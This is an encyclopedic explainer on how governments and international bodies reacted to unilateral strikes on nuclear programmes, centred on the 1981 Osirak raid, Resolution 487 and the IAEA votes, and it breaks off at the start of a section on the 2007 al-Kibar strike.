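# International diplomatic reaction to unilateral strikes on nuclear programmes

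## Which rules and forums do governments use when a nuclear programme is bombed?

Since 1981 Israel, joined in 2025 by the United States, has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The attackers wanted, among other things, to keep each country from getting nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council had not authorised any of the attacks. Other governments reacted quite differently each time. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the raid. After Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007, hardly any government protested. Opinion split over the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* noted that Egypt and Saudi Arabia strongly condemned Israel's opening attack, while France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. In March 2026, less than two weeks after Israel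 and the United States went to war with Iran, the Council condemned Iran for its attacks on neighbouring states.

A unilateral strike is an attack on a nuclear programme by one state or a few, without the UN Security Council's authorisation. Third states, which are neither the attacker nor the target, vary widely in their reactions. They can appeal to a treaty, vote in several forums, and use diplomatic phrases whose strength other diplomats know how to read.

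### The ban on force and its exception

Legal arguments about these strikes nearly always start from two articles of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty. Article 2(4) bars states from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The other exception to this ban is force that the Council has authorised.

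A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its action to the Council. It does so by letter, which other governments can endorse, dispute or ignore. In its letter of 10 March 2026, the United States claimed to be defending both itself and Israel, and described the war as part of an ongoing conflict with Iran. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, objects that there were no active hostilities between the United States and Iran just before the attack.

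Article 51 is hard to apply to strikes on nuclear sites, because building a reactor is not an armed attack. Lawyers therefore distinguish anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an armed attack that the defender says is imminent, from preventive strikes. A preventive strike is made against a threat that may arise later, when no armed attack is under way or imminent. The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It allows a state to strike first only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

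Lawyers still dispute whether the UN Charter permits any first strike, because Article 51 refers to self-defence if an armed attack "occurs". D'Alessandra calls anticipatory self-defence controversial and open to manipulation, but counts it as part of customary law, which develops from what states do and what they believe the law to be. Far fewer lawyers defend preventive strikes, which are aimed at threats that are not imminent. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, Israeli scholars who argued in Just Security that the June 2025 attack might be lawful, agreed that there is good reason to call preventive strikes unlawful, citing the Security Council's treatment of the Osirak raid.

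Whether a strike is lawful therefore depends a lot on what "imminent" means. On one reading, an attack is imminent only if it is already on its way. On the other, which D'Alessandra calls contextual, a threat is imminent if the defender faces its last window of opportunity to avert it. Suppose a country will finish moving its uranium equipment under a mountain next month, and could build a bomb two years after that. A strike next week would be unlawful on the first reading but perhaps lawful on the second.

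The case for the looser reading is serious, because a state that waits for a nuclear attack to begin may not survive it. But it also removes most of the difference between anticipatory and preventive force. The attacker usually holds the intelligence about when the window will close, and other governments cannot easily check it. According to D'Alessandra, the United States and Israel seemed to rely on the last-window argument in 2025, and experts disagreed about whether the facts supported it. For the 2026 war, D'Alessandra found no public evidence of an imminent Iranian attack under either reading.

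Shany and Cohen tried to avoid the imminence problem by arguing that Israel and Iran had been at war since October 2023, first through the armed groups that Iran backs and then through direct exchanges of fire in 2024. If that is right, the June 2025 attack escalated an existing war and needed no separate justification as a first strike, though it still had to be necessary and proportionate. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, replied that Israel's own leaders had said the purpose was to stop a future nuclear weapon, and that occasional missiles from an Iranian-backed group could not make it proportionate to bomb nuclear plants and kill a country's military leadership. By 2026 Shany and Cohen thought their argument had weakened, because ceasefires had interrupted the fighting and the earlier strikes had set Iran's programme back.

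An unlawful use of force against another state is aggression, and D'Alessandra writes that aggression obliges all other states not to assist it, not to recognise its results as lawful, and to cooperate by lawful means to end it. A government that sells the attacker bombs or hosts its aircraft would therefore come close to accusing itself if it called the strike aggression. This is a reason to expect softer language from allies, even if their lawyers think the strike was unlawful.

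### Where governments vote

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution then passes if it has nine votes.

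The UN Security Council voted on three drafts in the spring of 2026. It adopted a resolution condemning Iran by thirteen votes, with China and Russia abstaining (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). A Russian draft that urged all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, then failed with four votes. In April, Russia and China vetoed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane that Iran had blocked, although it won eleven votes (AFP, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz*).

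The nine-vote threshold matters to the Russian draft because a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only when a draft has at least nine votes in favour. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* illustrates this rule with an earlier American vote. A permanent member can therefore protect a friend without using its veto, by persuading enough other members to abstain. A list of vetoes will miss such cases, as well as any drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because they expect to lose.

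A single permanent member cannot prevent the Security Council from discussing a strike. Procedural decisions, like substantive ones, need nine votes, but Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* confirms that the veto does not apply to them. The Council can therefore hold an emergency meeting about a strike by one of its permanent members and then fail to adopt anything.

When a permanent member has done the bombing, Article 27(3) of the Charter offers a partial remedy. It requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes to impose sanctions or authorise force. Gaston (2026), in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, reports that several governments circulated a draft Assembly resolution during the 2025–26 session to encourage members to follow the rule more often, but did not table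 it.

The Council has an advantage over every other forum because UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where all 193 members have one vote each, can only make recommendations, and those on peace and security need two thirds of the members present and voting. As written, Article 12 of the Charter also stops the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but Gaston notes that the two bodies now routinely handle the same crisis at the same time and that the International Court of Justice has accepted this practice.

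A question blocked in the Security Council can reach the General Assembly in two ways. Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours when a veto, or the threat of one, has deadlocked the Council. An emergency session is faster and draws more attention, but it gives the Assembly no new powers. Since 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject.

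Neither procedure guarantees a result. After the United States vetoed a Gaza ceasefire resolution in June 2025, the Assembly adopted its own, which UN Geneva (2025) described as not binding but politically and morally weighty. After the Hormuz veto in April 2026, the Assembly held a debate, but no resolution followed. Gaston suggests that the Assembly was therefore partly responsible for the "missed opportunity" many delegates complained of. With enough votes, the Assembly can go further than the Council. United Nations University's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024) reports that in 1981 the Assembly called on all states to stop supplying Israel with arms, which the Council had not done.

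### The nuclear agency

The remaining forum is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which promotes and inspects civil nuclear technology. Its inspections and accounting are called safeguards, and *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes their purpose as ensuring that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on their nuclear material. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the treaty before the strikes on them, but Israel has never joined.

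Two IAEA bodies can pass resolutions: the annual General Conference, which all members attend, and the 35-state Board of Governors, which meets more often and handles most political matters. Under the IAEA's Statute (1956), both decide most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. This makes the IAEA attractive to governments that expect to lose in the UN Security Council. In June 2025, on the eve of Israel's attack, the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes out of 35, according to the BBC's *Global watchdog finds Iran failing to meet nuclear obligations*.

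The IAEA Statute's enforcement powers were written for states that cheat on inspections. When the Board finds that a state has not complied, it must report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly and call on the state to remedy the violation. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off technical assistance and demand the return of materials. The Statute has no matching procedure for a state that bombs an inspected site, so members have to rely on the General Conference's more general powers. The Conference can debate the attack, make recommendations and, by a two-thirds majority, suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute.

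A state whose nuclear sites are bombed can itself be accused of breaking the rules. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran refused to let inspectors into the damaged facilities, and on 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Its foreign ministry complained that the resolution did not acknowledge the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The referral does not itself impose sanctions. A similar one in 2006 led to several rounds of Council sanctions on Iran, but China and Russia opposed the 2026 referral and could veto any measures that followed.

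### A scale of reactions

Comparing reactions across 45 years requires a common scale. The statements in the table are invented answers from a third government's spokesperson, given just after state A has bombed a reactor in state B.

| Reaction | Invented statement | What the speaker has done |
|---|---|---|
| Open support | "A was right to destroy this reactor." | Endorsed the strike |
| Expressed understanding | "We regret the use of force, but A faced a threat that no government could ignore." | Excused the strike without endorsing it |
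| Silence | "We have seen the reports and have no comment." | Offered no judgement |
| Concern or a call for restraint | "We are deeply worried and urge all sides to step back." | Worried about the consequences and blamed nobody |
| Condemnation | "A's attack violated the UN Charter." | Called the act wrong or unlawful |
| Material penalty | "We are halting arms deliveries to A." | Made A lose something |

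A statement counts as condemnation if it says that A did wrong, whether or not it uses the word "condemn". "We condemn all violence in the region" is only concern, because the speaker has not said that A did anything wrong. "This strike cannot be reconciled with Article 2(4)" is condemnation. "A has the right to defend itself, and we call for restraint" is harder to classify. The speaker does not say that this strike was self-defence but offers A an excuse, so the statement counts as expressed understanding. The French and German position of June 2025 was close to this.

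Votes can be placed on the same scale. A vote for a resolution condemning the strike counts as condemnation. An abstention could mean many things, so its classification has to depend on the ambassador's explanation. Reactions to the target's retaliation need a separate entry, since a government can condemn the retaliation without commenting on the original strike.

Even a correctly placed statement is imperfect evidence of what a government thinks. Officials speak to allies, neighbours and voters at once, and may publicly denounce a strike they privately welcome. Silence is even weaker evidence, because it can come from approval, fear, lack of information or a preference for private protest.

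Votes can also misrepresent governments' views, because governments bargain over the wording and consider who proposed the text. The Hormuz draft went through six versions in nearly three weeks, Kuwait's ambassador said in UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* (2026). Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, reported that the sponsors kept weakening it in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. A vote for the final version shows what a government could accept, which may differ from what it wanted. Mishra reported that Latvia agreed with the stated aims of Russia's call for an end to the fighting but voted against it, because Latvia would not take a lesson on the use of force from a state that was itself violating the same principles.

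Actions that require a government to give something up are harder to fake. If a state condemns a strike but keeps selling the attacker weapons, the sales are probably better evidence of its priorities than the condemnation, though they may show only that it needs the money.

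## Why did the Security Council condemn the 1981 Osirak strike unanimously, and what did it cost Israel?

The Security Council's vote to condemn Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 was unanimous largely because the United States had made sure that the resolution contained no penalties. The United States also held back four fighter jets that Israel had bought, but it was delivering them by early September. Many other governments wanted much harsher penalties. A few small ones followed, but Iraq got no compensation and Israel kept its main nuclear sites closed to inspectors.

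### The raid and Israel's case for it

On the evening of Sunday 7 June, Israeli aircraft crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad, which Iran had bombed in September 1980. Eight F-16s each carried two large bombs, according to Military Periscope's *F-16 Fighting Falcon multirole fighter*. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

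Israel struck a French-built research reactor that was almost finished and had never run. Iraq named it Tamuz-1, but most people call it Osirak, after the French Osiris design. Israel announced the raid the next day, so the Security Council did not have to debate who was responsible. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, added that Israel would try to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it.

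On 12 June, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the raid at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981). He claimed self-defence under Article 51, so he had to explain how a research reactor could amount to a threat of attack. He began with Iraq's intentions, saying that Iraq had fought Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973, had never signed an armistice and still considered itself at war. He said that in 1974 it had tried to buy a type of reactor suited to making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. When its supplier offered a lower grade of uranium for Osirak, Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade. It was also buying laboratories that could extract plutonium, he said, although it had plenty of oil and no programme for nuclear electricity.

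Iraq's supplier had promised it about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which Blum said would make three or four bombs. Alternatively, Iraq could use the reactor to produce enough plutonium for one bomb a year. Either way, he said, Iraq could have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s.

That was still some years off, so Blum also had to explain why Israel had attacked in June 1981. He said that Osirak would start up within weeks and that bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, so Israel had to strike before then or lose the option. He added that Israel had already asked European governments to stop helping Iraq, and that they had not listened. This is an early version of the last-window argument that lawyers debated again in 2025.

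### Why other governments rejected it

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970, and had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Israel had not joined the treaty and did not let inspectors into its main reactor, at Dimona. Many speakers mentioned this contrast. Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, came to New York to defend his inspectors at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) on 19 June.

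Eklund described two ways Iraq could get bomb material out of a reactor like Osirak. The first was to steal the fuel. To detect theft, inspectors checked the fuel elements when they arrived, counted them on later visits and looked for dummies. None of the roughly 12 kilograms of uranium delivered was missing in January 1981. The second was to surround the reactor's core with natural uranium, some of which would turn into plutonium. Eklund accepted that this might yield up to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, but said inspectors would see such a large structure by eye.

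Israel had also claimed to have destroyed a secret laboratory under the reactor. Eklund replied that inspectors knew the room well. It held the machinery for the control rods, and a thick ceiling of concrete and steel shielded it from radiation, so nobody could have made plutonium there.

Blum answered with a memorandum by three French scientists who had studied the project. Inspectors came to Osirak no more than three or four times a year, announced their visits and could look only at what Iraq had declared. Iraq could also reject individual inspectors. These were real weaknesses. Eklund could show that Iraq had not diverted any uranium so far, but he could not promise that it would never expel the inspectors and build a bomb.

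But even if Blum was right about the inspections, his case still required an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. The Philippine delegate made this point at the UN Security Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), arguing that Israel's attack would have broken international law even if Iraq had designed the reactor for bombs and was about to switch it on, and that Israel could have taken its evidence to an international body instead.

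Uganda's ambassador argued at the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) that the raid failed the *Caroline* test, because Israel's leaders had publicly described months of planning and rehearsal. The British ambassador, Anthony Parsons, agreed that there had been neither an armed attack nor an overwhelming need to act at once. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, called it absurd to apply a nineteenth-century test to a country facing nuclear destruction.

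To support that view, Blum had twice quoted Humphrey Waldock, the president of the International Court of Justice. Waldock had written that it would be a "travesty" to make a state wait for a possibly fatal first blow. An Iraqi delegate then read out the whole passage, which was about an armed attack that was "manifestly imminent" under the strict *Caroline* doctrine, when the United Nations had failed to act in time. Blum had left out those conditions, which Israel could not easily meet.

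Ireland's ambassador gave the most careful reply to Israel at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). He said Israel first claimed that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years, then assumed that Iraq would use it, although this would kill many of the Arabs who lived in and around Israel. Israel concluded from these predictions that it could attack immediately, and it alone would judge whether they were sound. If that counted as self-defence, he argued, Iraq could presumably bomb Israel, which many governments believed already had nuclear weapons. He admitted that this last argument was hard to refute.

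Some governments also had self-interested reasons to condemn the raid. France had sold Iraq the reactor and lost a citizen in the bombing. Its ambassador called the idea that Iraq could use Osirak to make plutonium for weapons "groundless". Saying anything else would have embarrassed France, but Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, could quote French officials who had told the *New York Times* that the reactor could in theory make enough plutonium for a bomb.

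Britain said that Iraq had been unable to make material for nuclear weapons. Its ambassador, Parsons, also denied that his government had privately "breathed a sigh of relief", and Ireland's ambassador denied something similar. The suspicion must have been common for two ambassadors to answer it. Israel's ambassador, Blum, encouraged it by telling the Council that several states in the Middle East and beyond were sleeping more easily. The public record cannot establish what those governments privately felt.

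Many poorer countries also saw the raid as an attack on their right to advanced technology. Uganda's ambassador warned that if Israel went unpunished, the third world would remain scientifically backward for good. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of states outside the Cold War alliances, issued a statement that Cuba read out at the UN Security Council's *2285th Meeting* (1981). The statement called for compensation, for an end to American aid that might encourage Israel, and for measures under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that lets the Council impose sanctions. Niger, a Council member, said it was ready to vote for sanctions.

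The Soviet Union agreed, and used the debate to attack the United States. Its ambassador quoted a *Washington Post* report that American officials had helped Israel estimate how much damage 2,000-pound bombs would do to a nuclear plant. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, called it false and malicious to suggest that her government had encouraged the raid or known about it beforehand.

More than 50 speakers took part in the debate. Mexico's ambassador, who chaired it, concluded that governments were unanimous in their view of the raid and that speakers wanted the Council to go beyond condemnation, which it did not do.

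### What Resolution 487 contains and leaves out

On 19 June the Council's fifteen members voted unanimously for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981). In the preamble they noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that Israel had not, and they quoted Article 2(4) in full. Seven numbered paragraphs follow:

1. The Council "strongly condemns" the attack, which it calls a "clear violation" of the Charter.
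2. It calls on Israel not to carry out or threaten such attacks again. Begin had just threatened one.
3. It describes the attack as a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system, which had been Eklund's complaint.
4. It recognises the right of Iraq and all other states, "especially the developing countries", to peaceful nuclear programmes.
5. It calls on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and to do so urgently.
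6. It considers that Iraq has a right to "appropriate redress" for the damage.
7. It asks the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed about how states carry out the resolution.

France, with British support, had proposed three of these elements on 15 June: condemnation, an appeal to stop, and reparation. The paragraph on peaceful nuclear programmes met a demand that Ireland, Spain and the non-aligned countries had made.

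The resolution imposed no sanctions or arms embargo and set no consequences if Israel ignored it. The Council set no amount or deadline for the redress and appointed nobody to assess the damage. It also avoided the word "aggression", which Uganda had wanted. Under Article 39 of the Charter, a finding of aggression is one of the grounds on which the Council can impose sanctions. The members instead referred to a "danger to international peace and security", which is close to Article 39's "threat to the peace" but not identical.

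The Council's resolution did not mention self-defence. But the Council clearly rejected Israel's claim to it by calling the strike a clear violation of the Charter, which a lawful act of self-defence cannot be. It did not say whether Israel had acted unlawfully because nobody had attacked it, because no attack was imminent, or because it had not tried hard enough to settle the matter peacefully.

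The Council's members gave different reasons for condemning the strike. Spain said the Charter allows no right to preventive action at all. Britain said Israel had faced neither an attack nor an urgent need to act. Kirkpatrick told the Council just after the vote that the United States thought Israel had violated the Charter because it had "failed to exhaust peaceful means". On the American view, the same raid might have been lawful if Israel had first tried another year of diplomacy and it had failed. The unanimous vote is therefore strong evidence that governments thought this strike was wrong, but weaker evidence that they agreed on a rule about when such strikes are unlawful.

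Kirkpatrick added two more reservations. The United States still opposed the IAEA Board's resolution on the raid, adopted a week earlier, and it thought any redress had to take account of the "full legal context" in the region, which presumably included Iraq's claim to be at war with Israel. Earlier that day she had quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". On the scale of reactions used here, the United States both condemned the strike and expressed understanding for it.

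### The bargain behind the vote

The raid put the Reagan administration in a difficult position. Israel had used American aircraft and had attacked three days after Begin met Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who had made peace with Israel. An American envoy was trying at the time to prevent a war between Israel and Syria over Lebanon. Many Arab governments assumed that Washington had known about the plan. Analysts at the CIA (1981) wrote on 1 July that the raid had badly damaged Washington's ability to unite Arab states against the Soviet Union or bring them to talks with Israel.

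Reagan's advisers disagreed about how to respond. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to stop all military aid to Israel. Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, opposed this, with support from Richard Allen, the national security adviser. They settled on delaying the delivery of four F-16s. This is Haig's account, as Israel's ambassador reported it in a cable on 10 June (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1981). Haig had told the ambassador a day earlier that the United States would not punish Israel, and he blamed the Pentagon for forcing him to accept the delay. He may have exaggerated his resistance, since he was talking to the Israelis.

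On 9 June, Tanter, a member of Allen's staff, had already recommended in *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility* (1981) that the United States distance itself from the raid without taking extreme measures against Israel. Haig turned this compromise into a plan for the Security Council, which his colleague Walter Stoessel sent to Reagan on 12 June. According to the archive's summary of *U.S. Strategy for UN Security Council Meeting on the Israeli Raid* (Stoessel, 1981), Washington would condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". Reagan approved the plan the same day.

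Israel had promised to use American jets only for legitimate self-defence, and under US arms sales law a finding that it had broken the promise could have forced Washington to stop deliveries. Allen told Reagan on 15 June that he did not have to make any such finding. He wrote that the raid was "to be treated as a political rather than a legal question", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*. Four days later the United States did take a legal position at the UN, voting for a resolution that called the raid a clear violation of the Charter but carried no penalty.

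Embarrassment may have softened the American position further. In the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz describe how officials gradually learned that Israel had given the previous administration clear signs that it meant to attack. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, had sent several warnings in 1980, but they never reached the new administration's officials. Pulcini and Rabinowitz argue that these officials chose a milder approach once they understood that they should have seen the raid coming.

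Kirkpatrick told the Security Council that the United States had been willing to support reasonable action, but nothing "unfairly punitive" or harmful to Israel's basic interests. She thanked Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, for his restraint and good faith in the negotiations. But Hammadi said that the resolution should have included sanctions, and that it did not because the United States had a veto.

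Hammadi seems to have had to choose between asking for sanctions, which the United States would veto, leaving him with nothing, and accepting a weaker text that put the United States on record against Israel. Once he accepted the weaker text, his supporters had little reason to hold out. Uganda's delegate said that he was voting for it partly because Iraq found it acceptable. East Germany, Tunisia and the Soviet Union also voted for it, although East Germany called it the minimum, Tunisia complained that it fell far short of what the attack deserved, and the Soviet ambassador called the lack of sanctions a serious flaw.

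The United States also benefited from condemning the raid, because it could answer the charge that it had been an accomplice and repair some of the damage to its relations with Arab partners. Israel lost nothing it needed, so the United States did not have to use its veto.

### Four jets, twelve weeks

Reports from the time show that the United States withheld four F-16s from Israel over the Osirak raid, not six, the figure given in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US denies ruling to start sending on F-16s to Israel* (1981), the White House said in early July that it had suspended four jets, and that six more, due on 17 July, would wait for a review of whether Israel had broken the sales agreement. The figure of six probably comes from that second batch.

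Reagan seemed about to release all ten jets on 17 July, but that day Israel bombed the Beirut headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), causing many civilian casualties, and he withheld the aircraft. JTA's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s* reports that he thought it inappropriate to send such weapons during the fighting in Lebanon.

He lifted the suspension on 17 August. By then it covered 14 F-16s and two F-15s, according to JTA's *Israeli Envoy Denies Deal Was Made to Lift Embargo on Planes*. Haig said the United States had neither asked for nor received a promise that Israel would respect the sales agreement in future. The first four jets landed in Israel in early September, according to JTA's *Four of 14 Embargoed F-16s Have Arrived in Israel* (1981).

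The Osirak raid therefore delayed four aircraft by about twelve weeks, more than half of them after the raid on Beirut. Without the Beirut raid, the delay might have lasted little more than a month. The suspension was also a voluntary gesture. According to an internal American memo in the National Security Archive, the law required one only if the government found a substantial violation, which it had not done. Its writer supposed that officials had picked the F-16 because Israel had used it at Osirak, and expected other deliveries to continue.

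Begin was angry all the same. *Evron-the President* (Ben-Zur, 1981) records that his ambassador told Reagan on 11 June of Israel's "deep disappointment" at an unprecedented decision. Six months later, during another quarrel with Washington, Begin was still complaining that the Americans had punished Israel and left a signed contract unfilled (*Statement by Prime Minister Begin on US Measures Against Israel*, 1981). The PLO's spokesman, by contrast, said that nobody had taken the embargo seriously (The Press, *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*, 1981). Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, but the dates support the PLO's view.

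### Iraq's campaign at the IAEA

Iraq had better prospects at the IAEA in Vienna, where no state has a veto. On 12 June the agency's Board of Governors passed a resolution that strongly condemned Israel and recommended that the General Conference end technical aid to Israel and consider suspending its membership rights. The United States voted against the resolution the same day Reagan approved Haig's plan.

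Iraq spent the summer trying to get Israel expelled from the IAEA. The US State Department's *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a confidential report from that December, describes how the campaign failed. Suspension required a two-thirds majority, so the Americans needed a third of the votes cast to block it. They could not get them without Latin American countries, several of which were close to abstaining.

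Britain and other members of the European Community offered Iraq a compromise draft. They proposed to strongly condemn the raid, suspend new technical aid to Israel, look for ways to give Iraq more aid, and warn that another such attack could call into question Israel's relationship with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq refused because it wanted Israel removed from the agency.

But many of Iraq's own allies disliked the idea of expelling Israel, because they wanted inspectors inside its reactors and Israel was less likely to admit them if it had left the IAEA. Algeria submitted a softer text that would have suspended Israel's rights until it complied with Resolution 487. The United States then threatened to walk out of the conference and reconsider its role in the agency if Israel lost its rights. Enough wavering governments changed their position to block the text. Iraq retreated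 again and agreed to postpone the question of suspension for a year.

The General Conference adopted what remained of the resolution on 26 September by 51 votes to 8, with 27 abstentions. The United States, Israel and six Latin American countries voted against it, while Japan and all ten members of the European Community abstained. The resolution called the raid an attack on the IAEA itself, immediately ended technical aid to Israel, and asked states to stop supplying Israel with nuclear material and technology that it could use for weapons.

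The aid had been worth about $145,000 in 1980, so losing it did Israel little harm. Suspension would have mattered more, and judging by the count, American lobbying did much to prevent it. Suspension required two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If the same 51 countries had voted to suspend Israel, its defenders would have needed 26 votes against, which meant turning at least 18 of the 27 abstainers into open opponents. Iraq's diplomats evidently believed that the Americans could win over that many.

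Iraq may have misjudged the European offer. The Europeans had been ready to condemn Israel and cut its aid, which was most of what Iraq eventually got. By holding out, Iraq won some tougher language and a promise to consider suspension in 1982, but it lost Western Europe's votes.

### Support for blame and support for punishment

In November Iraq took its case to the UN General Assembly, where it won every vote by a wide margin. On 12 November the Assembly was debating the IAEA's annual report, which it normally approved without a vote, and Iraq proposed two amendments. One called on states not to use force, including armed attacks on nuclear installations, and did not name Israel. It won 130 votes, including that of the United States. The other described Israel's raid as a serious threat to IAEA safeguards. It won 119 votes, but the United States and Israel voted against it.

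The next day the Assembly went much further in resolution 36/27. It demanded that Israel pay compensation, called on all states to stop supplying Israel with arms, and asked the Security Council to investigate Israel's nuclear activities and take enforcement action. The resolution passed by 109 votes to 2, but 34 countries abstained.

| Text in 1981 | Main content | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
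|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 487 | Condemnation and redress, no penalty | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| General Assembly amendment, 12 November | Raid was a serious threat to safeguards | 119 | 2 | 10 | 91% |
| General Assembly resolution 36/27 | Arms embargo, enforcement action, compensation | 109 | 2 | 34 | 75% |
| IAEA General Conference resolution | End of technical aid, possible suspension in 1982 | 51 | 8 | 27 | 59% |

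Fewer governments supported the texts as they moved from blaming Israel to punishing it, but few changed their minds about the raid itself. Of the 45 speakers in the Assembly's debate, all except Israel and the United States condemned the attack and rejected the claim of self-defence, according to the US State Department. Most Western and Latin American countries abstained on resolution 36/27, explaining that they condemned the raid but had reservations about parts of the text. At the IAEA, too, most of the countries that abstained or voted no gave legal or procedural reasons.

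The pattern has exceptions. The three bodies have different members, so the cleanest comparison is between the two Assembly votes on successive days. The number in favour fell by only ten from the first vote to the second, and abstentions rose partly because some countries that had not taken part the day before abstained. The text with the lowest share in the table involved only a trivial sum of money, but it also threatened Israel's place in the agency, which may explain the low share.

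Penalties put off many of Iraq's supporters, but other things did too. In a further vote on 4 December, on a resolution about a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, Iraq got the Assembly to say that Israel must immediately place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The resolution imposed no penalty, yet it won only 107 votes, with 31 abstentions. Some governments were evidently tired of seeing the raid brought into every debate, or unwilling to single out Israel's nuclear programme.

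The arms embargo was only a recommendation, and the United States, which supplied Israel's fighter jets, voted against it. The F-16s had been arriving for more than two months by the time of the vote.

### The credentials vote of 1982

The State Department believed Israel was now on probation at the IAEA. Its analysts expected tempers to cool by the next General Conference if Israel avoided new violent incidents. But within days of their report Israel annexed the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria, and in June 1982 it invaded Lebanon.

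In September 1982 the General Conference of the IAEA rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, the documents that entitle diplomats to represent their country at a meeting. American diplomats had feared this tactic a year earlier, because excluding Israel this way took only a simple majority, while suspending it took two thirds. The American delegation walked out on instructions from Washington, and the United States withdrew from the agency's work. It returned in February 1983, after the agency had clarified Israel's status. According to the Wilson Center, the administration said it returned because the IAEA's safeguards were important and there was no alternative.

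The credentials vote was probably the most serious diplomatic setback Israel suffered in the dispute, though the war in Lebanon makes it impossible to say how much of it was a penalty for Osirak. The American response also discouraged a repeat. Governments that wanted to punish Israel through the IAEA had learned that doing so might drive the United States out of the agency, which would have left inspections much weaker.

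Official American opinion of the raid later improved. In 1991, just after the United States had fought Iraq, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney praised Israel's "outstanding" operation for making the American campaign easier, according to the Wilson Center.

Israel met neither of Resolution 487's two specific demands. It never paid Iraq for the reactor, and it still does not allow the IAEA to inspect Dimona. Ireland's ambassador had predicted before the vote that Israel was unlikely to pay redress. Blum told the Council that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves", and asked what reward was appropriate for Iraq, which he accused of planning a nuclear attack. By November the General Assembly was complaining that Israel had not complied, as United Nations University notes.

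## Why did hardly any government protest the 2007 bombing of al-Kibar?

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, and hardly any government protested. The most likely reason is that neither Israel nor Syria wanted a public argument. Israel did not admit what it had bombed until 2018. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, but said their bombs had done no damage, and it did not ask the UN Security Council to meet. Other governments therefore never had to vote on the raid, and few liked Syria enough to raise it themselves. Syria became harder to defend once it was known that the target was a reactor.

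### What Israel and Syria admitted

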